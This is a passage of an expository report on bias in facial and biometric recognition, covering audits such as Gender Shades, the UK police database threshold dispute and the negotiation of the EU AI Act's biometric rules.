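Keyes called for an audit with photographs of trans people, and Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) carried one out in *How Computers See Gender*. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people used to describe their own gender, and ran them through commercial services that classified gender. The table shows the share that each service classified correctly.

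| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average error rate for trans men was about 12 times the rate for men. Scheuerman and colleagues worked out the zeros in the last row from the services' design rather than measuring them, because no service could return anything but male or female.

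The researchers kept only clear, unfiltered pictures with one visible face, and everyday images would probably have given worse results. However, people who post under #transman may not look like trans men in general, and some of the men under #man may be trans. The services have also changed since 2019, so the results apply to that year's products.

To show how these services treated trans people, the team had to scrape trans people's photographs. Karl Ricanek's much-criticised collection of transition videos also began with scraping. The team took more care than Ricanek had. They stored no usernames, avoided services that reserved the right to reuse the pictures, and destroyed the files afterwards. But without the files, nobody can test today's services on the same pictures to see whether they have improved.

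For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people, including three who worked in technology. All 13 had serious concerns about automatic gender recognition, and none could think of a benefit for the people using it. Seven thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, some because computers seem objective or because one cannot correct them. Three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better, including a technologist who said the reaction would be "Oh, this machine is stupid".

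The interviews involved thirteen people, recruited largely through Facebook groups and personal contacts, and mostly concerned hypothetical uses, so they don't show how common these opinions are. They are more useful for the reasons people gave. Better accuracy would not address two of these. Several people objected to being classified without their consent, and one technologist said that adding categories would not help because appearance does not reveal gender.

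### What vendors and newer models do now

Two of the largest vendors have since cut back on gender classification. Google removed gender labels from its Vision service in February 2020 and now labels people "person", according to *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026). Microsoft stopped offering gender inference to new customers of its face analysis service in June 2022 and gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature. It kept the capability for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people.

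Amazon and the Chinese service Face++ still classify faces as male or female. Ferreira and Valença checked documents from Amazon, Face++ and Google against 19 recommended practices. None of the three had published a policy on how gender recognition should treat gender. The audit counted a practice as missing whenever it found no public evidence of it, so it measures what the companies disclose better than what they do.

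In its defence, Amazon says it makes no claim about anyone's identity. Its cloud division, AWS, tells developers that the predictions concern physical appearance and are best suited to statistics about groups, such as the proportion of users who are women. For example, AWS says the software might label a male actor in a long-haired wig as female. A copy of the documentation on MetaCPAN, a software library site, includes advice against using the predictions for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services.

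For group statistics this is a reasonable defence, since errors about one or two people in a hundred barely change a percentage. But the advice is not binding. AWS's *FaceDetail* reference page still lists predicted gender among the attributes the service can return for each face, and the customer decides whether to use it for a headcount or to control entry to a changing room.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary sentences, need no fixed list of genders, but researchers often test them with one. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) measures bias in six such models by searching their captions for gendered words in one test and comparing the probabilities of "his" and "her" in another. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) divided 220 face photographs by perceived binary gender for *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender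 bias*. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses images of faceless figures with no visible sign of gender, yet one of its prompts asks the model to guess whether the person is male or female.

Tests with two gender categories can show whether a model links nurses with women, and the faceless figures are a good way to expose a stereotype. But these tests would miss a model that misgendered every non-binary person it described. Tests can include a non-binary option, at least for text. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) asks language models to infer a person's gender from pronouns and accepts "non-binary" as an answer. In one of its examples, the model ignores the pronoun "xe" and answers "male" because the person is called Alex.

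### Bodies the designers did not expect

A disabled person locked out of their phone often wants something different from a trans person whom an advertising screen has misgendered. There is a correct answer to whether the person holding the phone is its owner, and the owner usually wants the system to get it right.

In *Areas of Strategic Visibility*, a statement by specialists in disability and technology, Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues (2021) explain why biometric systems often fail disabled people. Someone without fingerprints cannot enrol in a fingerprint system. Voice recognition cannot identify people who do not speak, and it may not distinguish between people who use the same machine-produced voice. Gait recognition assumes a regular way of walking, so someone whose condition varies from day to day may not match their own earlier recording. Face recognition works less well for older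 people with dementia.

The equipment around the matching software can exclude people even when the software itself is sound. People who cannot keep still may fail to register. Voice menus and cash machines time out before a slow user has finished, and doors lock before some people can reach them. Mankoff and colleagues cite one shopper who had to ask a stranger to forge a signature because the payment tablet was out of reach.

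Biometric systems leave people out partly because their training data rarely covers the full range of bodies. Developers also tend to remove outliers, as the gait researchers did with unusual clothing. Disabled people's data varies widely, so this cleaning is more likely to delete it. Average scores then look good because the people who would have lowered them are missing. Adding a single "disabled" category would not fix this, because many people have several impairments and impairments change over time.

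Mankoff and colleagues give few error rates, and much of the writing on the subject is prediction. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, a 2019 research roadmap, suggested that face analysis might fail for people with Down syndrome, achondroplasia or a cleft lip, and for blind people who do not face the camera at the expected angle. Researchers later tested the prediction about Down syndrome. *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome* (2024) found higher probabilities of false matches for this group across five algorithms.

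A phone's owner may never notice a false match, because the phone opens for them as well as for the stranger. Mankoff and colleagues had warned that software might learn to recognise a disability instead of the individual, so that people with similar impairments could get into each other's accounts. The Down syndrome result fits this explanation but does not prove it, and the researchers describe their study as preliminary.

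### Being counted and being exposed

The Down syndrome study recommends adding more faces of people with the condition to training databases. This would probably help, but people who are already vulnerable would have to hand over more data about themselves. Few people have any given rare condition, so their records are hard to keep anonymous. If the records leaked, someone could lose insurance, medical care or a job.

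Better data can also enable a system to detect disability, even if nobody asked for that ability. Researchers have detected Parkinson's disease from gait and from mouse movements, and autism from home videos. A gait system that works well for someone with Parkinson's might also reveal the disease, perhaps before diagnosis. Mankoff and colleagues report that HireVue, which analyses video job interviews, filed a patent for detecting disability. The stated purpose was to reduce discrimination, but an employer could use the same ability to screen out disabled applicants.

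Much of this data has beneficial uses. Clinicians analyse gait to diagnose and monitor neurological, cardiac and age-related disorders. Face recognition can spare someone with limited use of their hands from typing a passcode. Measuring how badly the algorithms served people with Down syndrome required photographs of them. Whether a use is acceptable depends largely on whether the person knows about the measurement, agreed to it and benefits from the result. A patient in a gait clinic normally meets all three conditions, but someone whose phone sends the same signal to an advertiser may not even know about it.

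Fairness testing is often the strongest reason to record gender or disability, but it does not require software to detect either. People can supply the labels themselves, as the participants in Sony's FHIBE dataset and the Instagram users in Scheuerman and colleagues' test did.

### Add a category, ask, or leave it out

For face verification, a wider range of training data is a good remedy if the people in it have consented and the developers can protect their records. It works much less well for gender recognition. Some researchers have trained systems on trans people's images, and Keyes accepts that they succeeded in a technical sense, but objects that the software still assigns gender from outside, while trans people know their gender from the inside. A working "non-binary" category would also be dangerous in practice, because the system would have to pick out non-binary people by sight,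 and anyone who wanted to harass them could use it to find them.

Asking people is simpler. The Berlin ticket machines could have had a button for the discount. Some men might have pressed it, but by Amazon's account a man in a wig might get past gender recognition too. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) proposes a middle way, arguing that because gender is self-identified, designers should consider the relationship between the user and the classifier. Letting users correct the result would help at a kiosk, but it would not help a pedestrian who does not know that a billboard has classified them, or the people in an archive of old photographs.

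Keyes recommends that designers not build gender recognition at all, and that they first ask whether they need to know gender. An advertiser who wants to sell cars can look for interest in cars. This argument is persuasive for billboards, ticket machines and toilet doors, where the gain is small and other methods exist. It is less persuasive when a blind person wants a description of who is in the room, which a sighted person gets at a glance. Microsoft's exception for Seeing AI serves that person, though the people described have not been asked. Scheuerman and colleagues would prefer labels such as "long hair" or "make-up", SciTechDaily reports. These would give blind users much of the same information and let them draw their own conclusions about gender.

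Abandoning face or fingerprint recognition altogether would take away something that many disabled people find useful. Mankoff and colleagues want systems that can adapt to the user, and they warn against a separate system for disabled people, which tends to fall behind when developers update only the main one. They also insist that no agency should require biometrics when deciding who counts as disabled or who qualifies for a service. A passcode or a member of staff at the counter lets people through even when the designers never thought of their difficulty.

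## Does exposing bias give power to the people it harms?

Someone whom a biometric system rejects or misreads sees one failure and cannot tell whether other people like them have the same trouble. An audit, in which someone other than the system's maker tests it for errors, often group by group, can show whether they do. Publishing the results embarrasses the maker, but the people harmed by the errors benefit only if someone with control over the system then acts.

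### Gender Shades

In the field's best-known audit, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ guessed gender from a face. They suspected that the usual test sets hid errors. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark collected to be geographically diverse, only about 22 of the 500 people were dark-skinned women. Misclassifying a third of those women would raise a product's overall error rate by about one and a half percentage points, which a buyer would hardly notice.

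Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with very light or very dark typical skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers classified faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and cover many shades. They grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker".

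| Error rate, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Face++ made almost no mistakes with darker-skinned men, so testing by skin colour alone or gender alone would have understated the problem.

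The portraits were posed and evenly lit, so everyday pictures would probably have produced more errors. People who quote the test often forget its limits. It measured how accurately systems guessed gender, not how accurately they matched faces, so it gives no error rate for a police search. It also used only two gender labels. The researchers assigned these labels from names, titles and appearance, and called them reductionist.

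### What the companies did

Microsoft and IBM both announced better versions within months. IBM ran its own retest on a similar set of politicians and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the original test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
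|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The three named companies had updated their products within seven months of the first audit, and the two unnamed ones lagged well behind in accuracy. Public embarrassment is the most likely reason, but the comparison was not an experiment. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and the named companies knew what kind of photograph the next test would use. The retest's 17% figure for IBM was nearly five times the one IBM reported itself, which is a good argument for letting outsiders do the retest. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) still describe the real-world impact of audits as hard to understand.

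Amazon disputed the result. Matt Wood, then an executive in its cloud division, replied that guessing gender and matching faces are different functions, that the researchers had used an old version, and that Amazon advised police to accept only matches with 99% confidence. Wood was right that the functions differ, but Amazon had not submitted its software to NIST's tests, and independent evidence raised doubts about its matching too. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, used the product's default confidence threshold of 80% to compare members of Congress with police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, a disproportionate share of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that 80%, the default it had chosen, was too low for police work.

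Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting NIST to measure differences between groups. In December 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms and found that false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. After that, it was hard for vendors to dismiss the issue as a dispute about gender labels.

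### The pauses of 2020

The companies changed who they sold to only after mass protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Within three weeks of the murder, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police departments until a national law governed the technology.

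The three pauses had different outcomes. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. In January 2024 journalists noticed that the US Department of Justice had listed an FBI project using Amazon's image-analysis service. Amazon replied that its ban covered face comparison in criminal investigations, which left other functions available. Microsoft wrote its refusal into the terms of its face service, so US police still could not use it. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform with a face-matching function for immigration and police officers. IBM maintained that this was not general-purpose facial recognition and so did not break its promise.

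American police could keep using facial recognition because specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI went on selling it to them. Still, the pauses took some of the largest technology companies out of the police market for several years, which no audit had achieved alone. Protesters could push for the pauses but had no say in their terms, and each company remained free to decide what its promise covered.

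### A threshold that lasted a month

In Britain, officials commissioned the audit themselves and kept the result private for more than a year. The audit concerned the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, including some of people whom police never charged, as Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* describes. Each search returns a list of people who resemble the person in the officer's image. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month.

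The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, upgraded the software in 2021. According to Wilding and Boffey, its tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven results across racial groups. In winter 2023 the ministry commissioned independent testing while working to increase the number of searches. By September 2024 police chiefs had the findings, which showed that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the image showed a woman, a Black person or anyone aged 40 or under.

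The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The council said this greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The following month the council lowered the threshold.

At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number of searches returning a possible match from 14,000 to about 3,500. The forces' case depends on how many of the missing 10,500 would have led to the right person, and no figure for that has been published. A possible match only gives an officer a candidate to check, and most candidates may lead nowhere. In Scotland in 2023–24, only about 2% of searches produced a positive match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective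 facial search*. If the national figure were similar, the higher threshold might have removed mostly matches that would have led nowhere, but it might also have removed some of the few correct identifications, including those of violent offenders.

Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". A detective trying to identify a rapist from a blurred image would not call losing a lead an inconvenience. But the police forces won the argument without having to show how many good leads they had lost, and nobody was there to ask them on behalf of the people in the database.

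### The laboratory's figures

The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the test results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) compared photographs of volunteers with about 180,000 custody images. In some searches the volunteer was absent from the database, so any match was false. The table gives the share of those searches that returned at least one wrong person at each of four thresholds.

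| Person in the searched image | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| *All groups: right person found when present* | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

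The victim of a false match is usually someone in the database who looks like the person in the image, most often of the same ethnicity and gender. In the laboratory's example, the victim could become a potential suspect in a police investigation.

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise, because the rate for white people as a whole was 0.04%, with a standard error just as large, and appears to rest on a single false match. But the gap is far too wide to be chance. At any given threshold, the rates in police use are likely to be higher than these, because the police database is about a hundred times larger than the test one and false matches increase with the number of comparisons.

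Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. But the Home Office said that at this threshold the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found that the software did so only 97.4% of the time. The police threshold is therefore probably close to or below 0.80, where the gaps are wide.

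Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut wrong results for Black women from 99 in every thousand such searches to 12, and lost fewer than two correct identifications in a hundred. The police make the serious objection that the volunteers' photographs were clear and close up. A grainy still scores lower even against the right person, so a threshold that loses few correct identifications in the laboratory may lose many in real cases. Raising the threshold also reduces the unfairness but shifts some of it from false matches to missed ones. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

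The laboratory added that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than the software does. When it recalculated the results at 0.70 as if the searched images followed the pattern of arrests, Black women's share of the wrong top candidates fell from 37% to 9%, and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. But Black women made up only 1% of the arrests in that calculation and white men 69%, so Black women still appeared as wrong top candidates about nine times as often as their share of the searches would suggest.

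### Who knew and who was left out

| Body | When it learned of the bias | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office | 2022, from its own tests | Replace or update the software |
| Police chiefs | September 2024 | Set the threshold, which they did twice |
| ICO, the data regulator | Late November 2025 | Investigate and demand answers |
| Police and crime commissioners | Not told before the results came out, by their account | Hold local forces to account |
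| People in the database | December 2025, from the news | Complain |

The Home Office had a remedy available. Biometric Update pointed out that the database ran a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times. Independent oversight was also limited. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the role of biometrics commissioner was vacant for nearly a year before William Webster started in November 2025. Meanwhile, the police inspectorate was calling on forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

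The commissioners, most of them elected to oversee local police forces, complained in a statement by their association, the APCC (2025), that nobody had told the affected communities about the failures. They said the absence of any proven harm was "more by luck than design".

The Home Office says in its defence that the software never makes decisions. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check every result, and both must find other evidence before acting. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. After the test results, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm and asked the inspectorate to check whether the safeguards worked.

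The inspectors reported in November 2026, and CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises their findings. In some cases officers had relied on a possible match without enough checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no note of why. This weakens the Home Office's defence, because the human check sometimes failed and a force that keeps poor records cannot know how often. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If that figure is comparable with the 56% of 2024, the police have not gone back to a strict setting.

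Publication brought more scrutiny. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations in August 2026 after auditing five forces, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. However, control of the threshold did not change.

### Better software, or less of it?

Some critics think the obvious response to an audit like this one, demanding software that works equally well on everyone, is a mistake. In the essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people had nothing to gain from better recognition by systems that police would control. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, argued in *Race After Technology* (2019) that cameras that fail to see Black people and police who watch them too closely can be part of the same unequal society,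 and that fixing the cameras may simply expose people to more surveillance. Luke Stark went further in *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), arguing that technology that sorts people by facial features is inherently dangerous because it lends itself to racial classification, and that governments should restrict it as tightly as nuclear material.

The laboratory's own data partly supports Hassein and Benjamin. Black people were 4% of the population of England and Wales at the 2021 census and nearly 10% of the arrests that the laboratory used, counting only Asian, Black and white people. If custody photographs are in proportion to arrests, error-free software would still search Black people's faces at more than twice the rate expected from their share of the population. The Essex Police cameras are a clearer example, because the bias researchers found was that the software identified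 Black men on the watchlist more reliably than anyone else. An auditor who checked only for false alerts would have had nothing to report.

The reply is that false matches harm people now, while a ban may never come. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who is Black, at home in front of his family after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. More accurate software, a stricter threshold or a detective who checked the lead might have prevented this. Some people in heavily policed areas also want the police to catch offenders. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in six months, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports a 10.5% fall in crime there but gives no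 comparison area, so the cameras may have contributed little to the fall.

The two sides are closer in practice than in their published work. Buolamwini later campaigned for a halt to police use, and dozens of AI researchers cited the 2019 audit when they asked Amazon to stop selling to police. Evidence of bias often gets a campaign for refusal a hearing, because officials who would ignore an objection to surveillance itself find it difficult to defend software that fails Black women. The strategy weakens once the vendor fixes the errors, because campaigners who objected mainly to bias have few arguments left and a government can present the improved product as the answer. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office published the bias findings alongside a consultation on expanding police access, which raised the possibility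 of searching passport and driving licence photographs. By November 2026 the Home Office was calling the replacement algorithm free of bias and paying £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.

An audit that covers more than error rates is harder to pass by buying new software. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) scored three British police deployments against legal and ethical standards, including whether affected people had any oversight, and all three failed. When later tests found live facial recognition in London fair at a high enough threshold, the Centre welcomed the improvement but said transparency and accountability were still unsettled.

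### How much bias is left?

The replacement for the police database comes from Idemia, a French company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on the company's own scale, the software identified the right person in all 3,513 searches and made no false matches in any group. This is a large improvement on the Cognitec results, and it weakens the forces' old argument that fairer searches must mean fewer leads, at least for clear photographs.

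The test produced no false matches in some 3,900 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300. In a database a hundred times larger, that rate could mean a false match in about 8% of searches, though a threshold near the top of the range would leave a wider margin. Outside that range of thresholds, gaps between groups reappear. At a setting strict enough to miss 5% of the people it should find, the software found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women. At a lax setting, people in their twenties had false matches about three times as often as people over 41.

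International tests also find large differences. According to CaraComp, even the best system as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio compares the extremes of many groups and does not show how common the errors are, since both rates could be very small. But when a police force searches millions of faces, even small error rates can produce many false matches, and older West African women would be wrongly matched more often.

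The Home Office expected the new algorithm to be operational in 2026, but in November of that year it promised that forces could start using it from 2027. Police are therefore still searching with the software whose bias their chiefs learned of in September 2024. Fairness after the switch will depend on the threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the department will recommend settings based on the evidence, and policing can consider later changes as "a matter of operational policy", the same discretion that police chiefs used in 2024 to bring the bias back.

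## Who shapes the laws and standards?

British police chiefs were able to reverse their own stricter threshold within a month because no statute set one. The European Union has tried to settle more of these questions in law. Its AI Act took three years to negotiate, and leaked papers from the talks show which governments asked for what on biometrics.

Three institutions make EU laws of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from all three then work out a common text in closed sessions.

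### A ban that began with exceptions

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to ban police from using live facial recognition and other live remote identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police could still use it to look for victims such as missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or a threat to life, and to search for suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use, but in an emergency could do so afterwards. Searches of stored footage would count as "high-risk" and be allowed if the system met requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

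Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023), in *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, describe reactions to the proposal. In June 2021 some governments, reflecting police concerns, asked for a separate law on police AI, but too few others supported them. The EU's data protection authorities wanted a ban on automated recognition of people in public places. EDRi (2021), a network of digital rights groups, asked for a ban on remote identification in public "for any purpose", which would have covered shops and stadiums as well as the police.

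The Commission kept its text, which gave the police an advantage because the draft already contained the exceptions they needed. Governments only had to defend those exceptions against supporters of a full ban, who needed to get the text changed.

### Parliament against the governments

The Council's position of December 2022 kept the exceptions and allowed police to use live identification for more crimes, including any that national law punishes with at least five years in prison. It tightened the rules in one way, by applying the same conditions to private firms that work for the police.

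Parliament voted for a complete ban on live identification in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, tried and failed to restore the exceptions. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) reports that members of all seven political groups had agreed to the bans beforehand.

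Even then, campaigners did not get everything they wanted. In *Big win for fundamental rights*, ECNL, a group that promotes civil society's legal rights, regrets that Parliament rejected bans on harmful AI in migration and a stronger role for civil society in enforcing the law. That enforcement role would have given community groups some policy influence after the law passed.

Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas argue that Parliament's text was a mistake because it would have stopped police from using live cameras to find a missing child, and a detective might have lost a suspect while waiting for a judge's permission to search recorded footage. They also ask why the Commission's draft put fewer limits on private companies than on the police. In *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, Gikay also argues against a complete ban.

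Few people would object to searching for a missing child, but the wider part of the exception concerns suspects, so that example is less useful for judging the whole. London, which is outside EU law, uses cameras to search for nearly 17,000 people at a time.

### What the closed meetings produced

For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of the governments' ambassadors. In November 2022 France's representative said the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments later supported France. A year afterwards France, Italy, Hungary and four other governments wanted to expand the list of crimes that would justify live identification, and Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. France also asked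 to keep the option of using religious or political signs, such as badges, to search for people involved in violent extremism.

In December 2023 the three institutions negotiated for more than 30 hours. One official told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, after a night of talks. The text that the governments brought to the talks later leaked, and Henning published it in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. The table compares it with the earlier positions and the final law.

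| Question | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Governments, December 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned | Three exceptions, 19 kinds of crime | Three exceptions, 16 kinds of crime |
| Searches of stored footage | High-risk | Serious crimes only, with a judge's approval | High-risk, with notice to regulators | High-risk, usually with approval, never untargeted |
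| Sorting people by race, religion or politics | Allowed, with notice | Banned | Banned unless linked to a specific crime | Banned, with an exemption for policing |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police, notice elsewhere | Banned in policing, borders, work and education | Banned in work and education | Banned in work and education |
| National security | Only military uses exempt | Only military uses exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

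The governments won most of these arguments, but Parliament narrowed the exception for suspects. The Commission's draft had covered the 32 kinds of crime on the European arrest warrant list. The final list has 16, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. The European Commission's *Recital 33* explains that the limit is meant to keep the technology for sufficiently serious offences. In an emergency, police must ask for approval within 24 hours, instead of the 48 the governments had proposed.

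The minutes are good evidence of what each government wanted, but not of how much France's lobbying changed. The exceptions for live identification were already in the draft before the ambassadors met. France's influence is clearer in the national security exemption, which was missing from the Commission's draft. France fought for it, and a source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that "we lost it". Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told them the exemptions would have little effect in practice, since national constitutions still protect people's rights.

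The rule on sorting people by race or religion depended on a late change in wording. First reports of the deal suggested that Parliament had won a ban, Henning writes, but experts from the three institutions still had to draft the detail. The ban in the final text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*, does not cover labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues take this to mean that police may use such systems freely. A narrower reading would let police sort only the images they already hold lawfully.

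People disagreed even about whether the law contained a ban. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* describes the law by its general rule, while Amnesty International's statement on the deal, *EU*, judges the law by its exceptions and calls it a "devastating precedent".

### What the companies got

Technology companies had more at stake in other parts of the EU AI Act. In the last weeks of the talks, France and Germany resisted rules for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, arguing that the rules would hurt European firms such as Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Police use of biometrics was another main obstacle. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reports that Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited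 live identification in return for concessions in other areas.

Governments sometimes argued on the companies' behalf. France's delegation warned in November 2023 that if the law did not permit wider use, firms might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role". The final text also lets companies judge whether some of their products are high-risk. In a working document that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, Parliament's legal service objected that this gave companies too much discretion.

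### What is in force now

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on live identification covers a system only if it identifies people remotely, works in real time, operates in a place open to the public and is used for law enforcement. A supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters falls outside this ban, though data protection law still applies. Police can use the exceptions to the ban only in countries that have passed a national law authorising such use.

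In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Reuters (2026) reports that governments and Parliament agreed on a version of it on 7 May 2026, and that critics accused the EU of caving in to Big Tech. The amendments became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) and took effect on 27 July.

The main change for biometrics is a delay to the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into other products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the existing bans are unaffected. The package also added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

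The delay postpones the Act's limits on searches of stored images, which are part of the high-risk rules. Once these limits apply, police will not be allowed to run such searches "in an untargeted way, without any link to a criminal offence" (*Article 26(10)*, reproduced on myctrl.tools). Until then, EU police forces that search custody photographs must follow data protection and national law but not these limits.

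Another amendment gives companies a broader legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should make fairness tests easier, but companies will also process more information about the people the tests are meant to help.

Danish Standards says one reason for the delay is that companies were supposed to have technical standards to work from before the rules applied, but the standards were not ready.

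### Who writes the standards

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and its training data to be representative, but it sets no error rate or other threshold. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that turn these requirements into procedures. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the law.

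Standards have extra weight in biometrics. Makers of most high-risk systems may check their own products, but a maker of a biometric system may do so only if it has fully applied the approved standards. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor.

The JTC 21 committee drafts the AI standards. CEN and CENELEC do not publish its membership, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other sites for people who mentioned the committee, and found 143 (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

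| Members identified | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
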